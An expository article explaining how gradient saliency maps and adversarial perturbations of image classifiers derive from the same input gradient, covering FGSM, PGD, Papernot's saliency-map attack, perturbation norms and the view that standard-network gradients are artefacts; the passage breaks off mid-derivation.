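# Gradient saliency maps and adversarial perturbations of images

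## What saliency maps and adversarial perturbations are

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "gazelle" or "ostrich". Since about 2012 the best classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set by training on labelled photographs. Nobody can tell from the weights why a given photograph got its label. Researchers try to explain the label with a gradient saliency map, a picture the same shape as the photograph that marks the pixels to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a photograph, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Researchers compute both saliency maps and adversarial perturbations from the same kind of derivative.

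*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) describes saliency maps as a form of explanation still in wide use. It also names the two problems that keep neural networks out of high-stakes work: small perturbations can cause errors, and people cannot see how the networks produce their outputs.

### From pixels to a gradient

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 150,528 values. Call the list $x$, and let each value run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The network passes $x$ through a stack of layers, each of them a simple operation such as taking weighted sums and replacing negative results with zero. The last layer puts out one raw score for every class it knows. These scores are the logits, and $z_c(x)$ stands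 for the logit of class $c$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}$$

The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability, and that class is the network's answer.

Training uses a number to measure how wrong an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one.

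Backpropagation carries that derivative down through the network by applying the chain rule from the last layer to the first, so that each layer reuses the result from the layer above. In training, it computes how the loss depends on the weights, and an optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. With the weights held fixed, the same calculation can continue one step further, to the image itself. This gives the input gradient, a list of 150,528 derivatives, one for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel value changes and all the others stay the same. The output can be the loss or a single logit, and either way one backward pass computes the whole list.

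### The saliency map

In December 2013 three researchers at Oxford proposed displaying the input gradient as a picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case in which the right answer is obvious. Suppose the logit were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, $z_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Then the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters to class $c$. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but very close to one particular image $x_0$ it behaves approximately like one:

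$$z_c(x) \approx z_c(x_0) + w \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad w = \nabla_x z_c(x_0)$$

One can treat the input gradient at $x_0$ as the weights of a linear classifier that is accurate only near $x_0$. To compute a saliency map, one differentiates the logit of the chosen class with respect to the image, takes absolute values, and keeps the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The result is one number per pixel, which can be shown as brightness.

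Simonyan and his co-authors used the logit rather than the softmax probability because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall, and they wanted to isolate the class in question. They gave this reason when describing a related technique, which synthesises a typical image of a class. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues later found in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that this gave clearer pictures on ordinary photographs. They offered the plausible explanation that a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark background are both balls, yet their gradients have opposite signs.

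Simonyan and colleagues also described the map's bright pixels as those that need the least change to affect the class score the most. They wrote that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. This is reasonable, but it is an assumption that does not follow from the derivative. The same pixels would be useful to an attacker.

The Oxford group tested this expectation in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest on photographs from 1,000 categories. In its localisation task, a program had to name the object and draw a box around it. According to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the task was meant to check whether programs learn the look of the object rather than just its surroundings. The Oxford network was trained only on labels, without boxes. For each of its five best guesses, the group computed a saliency map and took the brightest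 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background's. They then used a standard colour-segmentation program to divide the image into foreground and background based on these samples, and drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground.

This method got 46.4% of the test images wrong. The winning entry, which was trained on bounding boxes, got 29.9% wrong, and ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists no other entrant in the task. A better comparison is the Oxford group's entry from the year before, a fully supervised system of an older type, which had an error of 50.0% on the same data. The saliency method beat it with a map that needs only one backward pass, from a network trained without object locations. An answer with the wrong label counts as an error however good the box is, and the group's single network missed the right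 class on 17.7% of images in the separate classification task. If that network also supplied the labels here, bad boxes account for under 30 of the 46.4 percentage points.

That was a good early reason to trust saliency maps, but a limited one. Much of the segmentation came from the program itself, which needed only a rough seed of object-coloured pixels and then spread outwards by colour. The test also compared the result with the object's location, which may differ from what the network relied on. If a network recognised gazelles partly by the savannah behind them, an accurate map would highlight some of the savannah and score lower for it.

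### A forerunner

The idea of explaining a decision by a gradient was a few years older, as the Oxford paper acknowledges. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009, published in a journal in 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues defined the "explanation vector" of a data point as the gradient of the class probability at that point. Their strongest evidence came from chemistry. They trained a classifier to predict which compounds cause genetic mutations from counts of 142 molecular fragments, and ranked the fragments by average gradient. Nine of the ten fragments that chemists already knew to be harmful ranked near the top, and the five known to be protective had a mean rank of 138 out of 142.

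Baehrens and colleagues also experimented with handwritten digits. They took images of a "two", computed the explanation vector, and moved each image along it in equal steps towards "eight". The missing strokes of an eight appeared in many of the training images. The effect was weaker on test images, and some digits never reached the other class. They concluded that explanation vectors show how to edit a digit to change its label. Adversarial perturbations also edit an image to change its label, but in this experiment anyone could see the edit.

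The strokes are visible largely because of the type of classifier. The digit classifier gave no probabilities, so the group differentiated a smooth stand-in that compares an image with stored training examples. Under their formula, the gradient is proportional to a weighted average of training digits from the other class minus a weighted average from the digit's own class, so it looks like digits. The structure of a deep network does not force its gradient to look like anything recognizable.

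### The adversarial perturbation

Also in December 2013, a group mostly at Google and New York University reported that they could change a deep network's answer with edits that people could hardly see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would make the network assign an image $x$ to some wrong class $l$ of their choosing. That problem is too hard to solve exactly. They settled for minimising

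$$c\,|r| + L(x + r,\, l)$$

while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1, and searched over the constant $c$ for a setting at which the network really did answer $l$. The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pulls the image towards the wrong class. The optimiser they used works from gradients with respect to the image.

It succeeded on every network and image tested. On AlexNet, which won the ImageNet classification contest in 2012, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The paper shows randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet classified correctly before the change and as ostriches after it.

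The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction, not just its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations brought the network's accuracy to zero. Random noise around sixteen times as large made the digits barely readable to a person, but the network still got 51% right, because random noise almost never points in a direction that fools it.

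The more surprising claim was that the perturbations carry over to other networks. The group split the MNIST training set into two disjoint halves and trained a network on each. The smallest perturbations that fooled the first network had a modest effect on the second, causing 5.9% errors, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the group scaled the same perturbations up from 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. So the vulnerability is not specific to one network or one sample of training images, although the measurements cover only small networks on digits, and the transfer is far from complete unless the perturbations are enlarged.

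### Measuring and resisting small changes

To call a change small, one has to say how to measure it. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to the pixel values. Researchers use three norms:

- the L-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value;
- the L2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is ordinary straight-line distance;
- the L1 norm, $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$, is the total amount of change.

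The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Shifting all 150,528 values of a photograph by two brightness steps, which nobody will notice, gives an L-infinity norm of 0.008, an L2 norm of about 3 and an L1 norm of about 1,180. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in all three norms. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest norm an attacker may use, and it is meaningful only when the type of norm is specified.

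Within a budget, the standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the benchmark, although *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) credits work from 2013 as well. For an L-infinity budget, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

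The attacker computes the input gradient of the loss at the current image, moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and then applies $\Pi$, which pulls any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit. Then the attacker does it again, with a fresh gradient. (The fast gradient sign method, its simpler ancestor, spends the whole budget in one step.)

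Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At each step of training, one perturbs the images against the network as it currently stands and trains on the results. Formally, the network's weights $\theta$ should solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

where the inner maximum is the attacker's problem, PGD supplies an approximate answer to it, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial digits into training, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary ones. With PGD in the inner loop the gain in resistance was large. A network trained on clean MNIST images got 99.2% of test digits right, and only 6.4% after a one-step attack with a budget of 0.3; after adversarial training its accuracy was still 89.3% against the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues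 ran. Small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 collection) proved much harder. There the adversarially trained network managed 87.3% on clean images, where ordinary training reached 95.2%, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. These are results from 2017. Below, a standard network is one trained on clean images only, and a robust network is one trained to resist small perturbations, always within some stated budget.

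### What the map could mean

On a standard network, the saliency map usually looks bad, with bright pixels loosely concentrated around the gazelle and others scattered across the picture for no apparent reason. SmoothGrad, an early remedy, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced another, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, usually black, to the real image. The method then multiplies each entry of the average by the difference between the two images at that pixel value.

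A cleaned-up saliency map is still based on the input gradient, which *Almost for Free* (2026) calls the "core building block" of attacks by anyone with full access to the network. If an invisible change computed from this gradient can make the network label a gazelle an ostrich, it is unclear what a picture of the gradient explains about why the network answered "gazelle".

Researchers have given four answers. Some regard the map of a standard network as an artefact of derivatives that fluctuate between nearly identical images without bearing on the decision. Others think the map is accurate, and that the scattered pixels are part of real features that the network uses and people cannot see. People who study adversarial training tend to attribute the problem to the network, because people can interpret the gradient once the network is made robust. Others think gradients are unsuitable because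 they describe infinitely small changes, and that a better explanation would report how the output changes when part of the image changes by a finite amount.

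## Why both use the same gradient

Anyone who draws a saliency map and anyone who attacks a network needs to know how the output responds to small changes in the pixels. Let $f$ be the output, either a logit or the loss, and let $g = \nabla_x f(x)$ be its input gradient at the image $x$. For a small change $\delta$, the linear approximation behind the saliency map, a first-order Taylor expansion, gives

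$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + g\cdot\delta = f(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The saliency map displays the sizes of the entries $g_i$. The attacker uses the same entries to choose the changes $\delta_i$ that make the sum as large as the perturbation budget allows, or as negative as it allows if the aim is to lower $f$. The remark by Simonyan and colleagues that bright pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most" is literally true under this approximation. Raising the score by $a$ through pixel $i$ alone takes a change of size $a/|g_i|$, so the brightest pixel on the map needs the smallest change.

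The first-order approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the change or faster. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that an attacker who relies on it, under an L2 or L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$, misses the worst case by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$. Only experiments can show whether this error is negligible for a given network and budget.

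### The worst step under each budget

Without a budget the attacker could make $g\cdot\delta$ as large as he liked. With one, the best step depends on the norm.

Take the L2 norm first. The product $g\cdot\delta$ equals the length of $g$ times the length of $\delta$ times the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker can do no better than to spend the full length $\varepsilon$ with the angle at zero, which means moving along the gradient:

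$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

Under an L-infinity budget every pixel value has its own allowance of $\varepsilon$, and using one allowance takes nothing from the others. The attacker can therefore maximise each term $g_i\delta_i$ separately. The best choice is to move by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where $g_i$ is positive and downwards where it is negative:

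$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain} = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

Under an L1 constraint, the absolute changes to all the pixels can sum to at most $\varepsilon$. Changing pixel $i$ by one unit changes the output by $|g_i|$, so the attacker should put the entire change into the pixel where $|g_i|$ is largest, for a gain of $\varepsilon\max_i|g_i|$. If several pixels tie for the largest $|g_i|$, any split among them does equally well, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out. In a real image, the pixel soon reaches 0 or 1, and the rest of the change has to go to the pixel with the next-largest $|g_i|$.

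Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived all three steps from one formula. For an Lp budget with $p$ between 1 and infinity, and with $q$ defined by $1/p + 1/q = 1$, the worst step is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}$$

The exponent controls how much the sizes of the gradient entries affect the step. As $p$ goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0 and only the signs matter, which gives the sign step. At $p=2$, the exponent is 1 and the step is proportional to the gradient. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the step keeps only the entry with the largest absolute value.

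The gain is always $\varepsilon$ times the Lq norm of the gradient, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state in a lemma in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. For the L-infinity budget, this is the L1 norm. Lunk and colleagues start from this fact to explain why robust networks have sparser saliency maps.

### An example with four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels, and a model's score is a weighted sum of them with weights $w = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1, 0.05)$. The gradient of the score is $w$ for every image. A saliency map of this model shows the first pixel brightest, the second at two-fifths of that brightness, the third at a fifth and the fourth at a tenth.

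An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1 takes the sign step, which has an L2 length of 0.2 and moves the score by $0.1 \times (0.5+0.2+0.1+0.05) = 0.085$. If the limit is instead an L2 length of 0.2, the attacker moves the score most by stepping along $w$, which has length 0.55. The score then moves by $0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.11$. The table adds a third step of the same L2 length that changes only the first pixel.

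| Step | Changes to the four pixels | L-infinity norm | L2 norm | L1 norm | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the signs | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.085 |
| Along the gradient | 0.182, −0.073, 0.036, 0.018 | 0.182 | 0.2 | 0.309 | 0.110 |
| Largest entry only | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.100 |

Each step changes the score as much as possible for its size, measured in its own norm. The sign step looks weakest in the last column only because the table compares steps of equal L2 length.

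For comparison, suppose a coin toss decides whether to add or subtract 0.1 at each pixel. The effects on the score average zero, and their typical size (the root mean square) is 0.055. Using the gradient to choose the signs is therefore only about one and a half times as effective as choosing them at random, so an attacker gains little from knowing the gradient when there are only four pixels.

### What changes with 150,528 inputs

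Suppose a photograph has $n = 150{,}528$ pixel values, and their weights all have the same magnitude $m$, with any mixture of signs. In the sign step, every pixel value contributes $\varepsilon m$ in the same direction, so the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$. If the changes have random signs instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. The sign step therefore moves the score $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$ times as far as random noise of the same size.

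If $m$ is 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is two brightness steps out of 255, the sign step moves the score by 1.18. Random signs mostly cancel and typically move it by 0.003. If the score is the difference between two logits, a shift of 1.18 more than triples the odds of one class against the other, while a shift of 0.003 barely changes them. The same cancellation explains why Szegedy and colleagues found that heavy noise on digit images reduced accuracy less than a faint adversarial perturbation did.

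Real gradients have entries of unequal size, so the ratio is $\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2$. It reaches $\sqrt{n}$ only when all the entries have the same magnitude, and it falls to 1 when only one entry is nonzero. If the entries followed a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio would be about 310 for a photograph.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability grows as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixels, rather than in proportion to $n$ as the formula $\varepsilon m n$ suggests. The difference arises because network designers normally start training with weights whose size shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, since otherwise the sums inside the network would grow with the number of inputs. With these weights, doubling the width and height of an image doubles the effect of a sign step, while the effect of random noise stays constant. The group proved that the L1 norm of the loss gradient grows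 as $\sqrt{n}$ at the start of training for many standard architectures. In their experiments the growth persisted after training, although strong regularisation (extra terms in the loss that hold the gradient down) weakened it and eventually removed it.

### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the argument from many small contributions. It argues that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they are too linear. Earlier explanations mostly blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting. Engineers build networks from nearly linear pieces because this makes them easier to train. An image file with 8 bits per value discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore changes of that size. But in a linear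 classifier, enough of these changes can add up to a large change in the output if they all push it in the same direction.

If this is right, the best attack on a linear function should also work on a deep network. That attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x, y)$$

The fast gradient sign method computes an adversarial perturbation in one backward pass, the same as a saliency map. On one ImageNet photograph, a step of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, changed the label given by the deep network GoogLeNet.

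Their cleanest test used no deep network at all. They trained a logistic regression, which passes a single weighted sum of the pixels through a smooth threshold, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For this model the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation within an L-infinity budget. The error rate went from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. (That is a large budget for a photograph, but the pixels of MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits.)

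The worst perturbation for this classifier is the pattern of signs of its weights, reversed for one of the two digits. Goodfellow and colleagues printed this pattern and found it "not readily recognizable" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. Yet the weights are the whole model, and their signs correctly show which way each pixel pushes the answer. So a gradient picture can be unreadable to people and still be right about the model. The example makes gradients look a little less readable than they are, though, because a picture of signs shows a weight close to zero as strongly as the largest weight.

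The attack worked nearly as well on deep networks. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits at the same budget, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs at a budget of 0.1. As a control, a maxout network trained on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM digits. The cancellation argument predicts this result, since training with random noise rarely exposes the network to a direction that substantially raises its loss.

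These results show that the first-order term is enough to fool a nonlinear network. They are weaker evidence that linearity causes the vulnerability, because a linear classifier with small weights and a wide gap between its classes would resist the same attack. A comparison with a radial basis function network, a shallow model without the linear behaviour, supports the causal claim better. Its units respond only to images close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

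### Signs and magnitudes

A saliency map and an FGSM perturbation can look different even when they come from the same gradient, because the map usually keeps only the magnitudes of the derivatives and FGSM keeps only their signs. In the four-pixel example, the map is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05) and the perturbation is plus, minus, plus, plus, and neither can be worked out from the other. The fourth pixel is nearly black on the map, but FGSM changes it as much as the first. In a photograph of a gazelle, FGSM changes each pixel of empty sky as much as each pixel of the animal, provided the derivatives in the sky are not exactly zero.

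An L2 attacker keeps both signs and magnitudes. The absolute values of an L2 perturbation form the saliency map of whatever output the attacker differentiated, apart from the overall brightness and the merging of the three colour values at each pixel. Lyu and colleagues examined L2 perturbations for a small network trained on MNIST. Even magnified ten times, the perturbations were hard to interpret on their own. But when the group added them to the digits at that strength, a 2 lost its bottom right corner and became a 7, a 3 became an 8, and a 6 became a 5. The group judged only ten digits, by eye, and a digit on a blank background is about the easiest case, so this result is suggestive at most. It does mean that some of the strangeness of FGSM perturbations comes from taking signs.

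Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, worked out how far the sign step turns away from the gradient. For a gradient with $n$ non-zero entries, the cosine of the angle is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2}$$

In the four-pixel example this is 0.77, the ratio of 0.085 to 0.11. Cheng and colleagues proposed scaling the gradient instead of taking its sign. When they computed perturbations on one network and tried them on others, their version beat the sign version by up to 27.5%, and by 9.5% on average. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats taking the sign as a habit people adopted because it worked, and says the choice hardly matters in high dimensions.

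Both positions are consistent with the derivation. The sign step is optimal when the function is linear and a single step must use the whole L-infinity budget. An attacker who takes many small steps is far from that limit at first, and so does not have to change every pixel by the same amount.

### One logit or the whole loss

The two uses also tend to differentiate different outputs. A saliency map usually shows the gradient of one logit, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still defines the plain gradient map as that of the predicted class. An attacker usually wants the gradient of the loss, which the chain rule builds from the gradients of all the logits:

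$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\right)\nabla_x z_k$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the coefficients add up to 0, and one can rewrite the sum as

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\left(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

The attacker raises each rival logit relative to the correct one, giving the most weight to the rivals that already have the highest probability. Lyu and colleagues used this to explain their altered digits. When a network assigns most of the probability to two digits, two terms dominate the gradient, and the perturbation erases strokes of one digit while adding strokes of the other.

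A logit map can give a poor idea of which pixels an attacker will use. Let the gazelle logit have the gradient from before, (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.05), and let a second class, ostrich, have the gradient (0.5, 0.1, −0.1, 0.05). Suppose the network gives gazelle a probability of 0.9 and ostrich 0.1. The loss gradient is

$$0.1 \times (0,\ 0.3,\ -0.2,\ 0) = (0,\ 0.03,\ -0.02,\ 0)$$

The first pixel is by far the brightest on both the gazelle and ostrich maps. Changing it doesn't help the attacker, because brightening it in the image raises both logits by the same amount and doesn't affect which is larger. Only the second and third pixels can change the label.

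If the network's confidence in "gazelle" rose from 0.9 to 0.999, the loss gradient would shrink a hundredfold. Its signs would stay the same, so FGSM would take exactly the same step. (In practice a very confident network can make the gradient too small for the computer to represent, and then the attack fails for a purely numerical reason.)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding the same function $h(x)$ of the image to every logit changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla_x h$. The probabilities, labels, loss and loss gradient do not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Since $h$ can be any function, one could in principle build a network that classifies every photograph as before and is open to the same attacks, but whose logit-gradient saliency maps show an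 arbitrary image, such as a teapot.

This proves what is possible, but not that ordinary training adds a large common term to the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves found it puzzling that the gradients of ordinary networks are as structured as they are. Still, the proof means that part of a logit map may have no bearing on which class the network predicts.

A map of the softmax probability avoids this problem. Since $L = -\log p_y$, the gradient of the probability is

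$$\nabla_x p_y = -p_y\,\nabla_x L$$

so a saliency map of the correct class's probability is the same picture as a map of the loss gradient, only dimmer. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two networks can behave identically near an image, and have identical probability maps there, while their logit maps are very different.

Simonyan and colleagues had tried using the probability instead of the logit to synthesise typical images of a class, but the results did not stand out visually. The right output to use depends on what one wants to explain. A logit map may be enough to show what raises the gazelle score, but explaining why the network answered "gazelle" rather than "ostrich" requires the difference between the two logits, which the attacker also needs.

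### One gradient or many

A saliency map and an FGSM perturbation both come from a single gradient computed at the original photograph. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so its perturbation adds up the signs of gradients from many slightly different images, only the first of which is the original photograph.

If the loss were exactly linear, recomputing the gradient would change nothing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports that PGD is generally much stronger than FGSM, so on real networks the gradient must change noticeably within the perturbation budget. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) measures this change by the average cosine similarity between an image's FGSM perturbation and the one found by a ten-step PGD attack. A low value means the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to where the loss is high, even within the budget.

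### An attack that picks pixels from a saliency map

The derivatives of all the logits form a table, called the Jacobian, with a row for each class and a column for each pixel value. A row holds the effect of every pixel on one class, and its absolute values make a saliency map, while a column holds the effect of one pixel on every class. *The Neural Echo* (Wang, Gaa and colleagues, 2026) associates saliency maps with the rows and adversarial attacks with the columns. FGSM does not fit this scheme very well, since its gradient is a weighted sum of rows, but an attack from 2015 fits it much better.

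Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, wanted to change as few pixels as possible and to make the network give a particular wrong answer, the target class $t$. They borrowed the idea of a saliency map and adapted it to this purpose. For each pixel $i$, let

$$a_i = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

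so that $a_i$ is the effect of brightening the pixel on the target class, and $b_i$ is its effect on all the other classes together. The "adversarial saliency map" has the value

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0\\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A pixel gets a high value only if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. Unlike an ordinary saliency map, this map uses the signs of the derivatives and takes account of every class. It was defined for any network outputs, but the experiments used the logits because softmax produced extreme derivatives that made the map less accurate.

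Very few single pixels passed both conditions, so the group searched for pairs instead, adding the two pixels' $a$ values and their $b$ values before applying the rule. In their example, one pixel has $a = 5$ and $b = 0.1$ and fails because it slightly raises the other classes' combined score. Another has $a = -0.5$ and $b = -6$ and fails because it slightly lowers the target's score. Together they have $a = 4.5$ and $b = -5.9$, which passes easily.

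The attack sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, removes them from the search, recomputes the derivatives for the altered image and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the target class or when it has changed 14.5% of the pixels. A jump to full brightness is often the largest change a pixel allows, far outside the range where a derivative is likely to be accurate. Recomputing the map after every pair partly compensates for this inaccuracy.

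Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. They tried to make the network classify each of 30,000 MNIST images as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them, and successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. When the group darkened pixels instead of brightening them, the success rate over 9,000 attempts fell to 64.7%.

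This is close to the opposite of FGSM in terms of norms. Changing 32 pixels by at most 1 gives an L1 norm of no more than 32 and an L-infinity norm of up to 1. FGSM at a budget of 0.25 changes all 784 pixels, if no derivative is exactly zero, for an L1 norm of 196 and an L-infinity norm of 0.25. The changes are also easier to see than FGSM's. In one study, participants recruited online named about 90% of the digits correctly when the attack had altered fewer than 14.29% of the pixels, compared with 95.3% for untouched digits. But their task was to name the digit, which people can often do even when they notice a few dozen bright specks.

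The group also ran the attack on a completely black image, once for each target digit, to see which pixels the map would select when there was no original digit to alter. They could clearly recognise the target for 0, 2, 3 and 5. For the other six digits, LeNet classified the image as the target even though the group could not clearly see the digit in it.

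## The view that a standard network's gradient is an artefact

Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel values would allow. Researchers picture them as lying on a thin, curved sheet, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible images. Training corrects a network's outputs only for images on this sheet. LeNet, for example, was trained on handwritten digits, and nothing in that training determined its output for a black image with a few white specks. Most images made by slightly changing the pixels of a photograph also lie off the sheet, so training doesn't determine the network's outputs for them either. The input gradient has an entry for every pixel value, so it mixes the directions that run along the sheet with the far more numerous directions that lead off it.

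Some researchers conclude that a standard network's saliency map explains little. Their best evidence is the adversarial perturbation, in which a short step along the loss gradient changes the network's label for an image but not what a person sees. The gradient may therefore reflect only how the network happens to behave on inputs that are not real photographs.

*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that unless the gradient is part of what training optimises, there is in principle no reason for it to contain useful information about the classification. An extreme case is a classifier whose output is constant within each region of pixel space and jumps at the borders. It can classify every photograph correctly, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so its saliency map is black. The paper concedes that the gradients of real networks are often informative,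 and suggests that this is a side effect of training by gradient descent.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose that images have only two pixels, with brightness measured from mid-grey so that values can be negative. In every image the second pixel is exactly mid-grey, so $x_2 = 0$, and the label is the sign of $x_1$. A network computes

$$f(x) = x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

and answers with the sign of $f$. It classifies every image correctly. Its gradient is $(1, 10)$ everywhere, so the saliency map shows the second pixel ten times as bright as the first. Yet the second pixel never varies, and it cannot help to tell any two images apart.

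At the image $(1, 0)$ the score is 1. The nearest point where the score is zero is $1/\sqrt{1^2+10^2} \approx 0.1$ away, and the attacker reaches it by changing the first pixel by about −0.01 and the second by about −0.1. If the attacker could move only along the data, he would have to reduce $x_1$ from 1 to 0, a distance of 1, so leaving the data makes the required perturbation about ten times smaller.

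A network that computed $x_1$ alone, or $x_1 - 10x_2$, would give the same answers on all the data but have a different gradient. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the same point about natural images, where changing a model's gradient in directions that point out of the manifold does not affect its predictions on those images. Test accuracy therefore cannot distinguish these networks.

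The map still describes the function correctly, since the network does respond ten times as strongly to the second pixel. This matters to anyone who plans to use the network with a camera that might get dust on that pixel. The map misleads only a reader who wants to know how the network sorts the images it was built for.

The weight of 10 on $x_2$ is left over from before training. Gradient descent changes this weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to it, and that derivative contains $x_2$ as a factor. Since $x_2$ is zero in every training image, the derivative is also zero and the weight does not change.

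### Weights that training leaves alone

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a simple kind of neural network. It has $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units, and it chooses between two classes by the sign of

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x)$$

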